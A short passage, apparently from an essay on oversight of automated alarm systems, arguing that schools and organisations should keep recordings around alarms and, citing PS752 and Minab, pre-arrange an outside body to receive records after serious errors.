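Limited storage is seldom a good reason not to keep the recordings. If the school in the running example saves ten minutes of video around each alarm, it collects about 17 hours in 50 school days. It can delete the footage of cleared students after a fixed period unless someone has complained or opened an inquiry.

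Getting access to the records is harder, as PS752 and Minab show. Before the system goes live, an organisation should decide which outside body will receive a copy after a serious error, and set a deadline for that body to publish what it can. If the organisation waits until after the error, the people with the most to lose from the findings may get to decide whether to release them.
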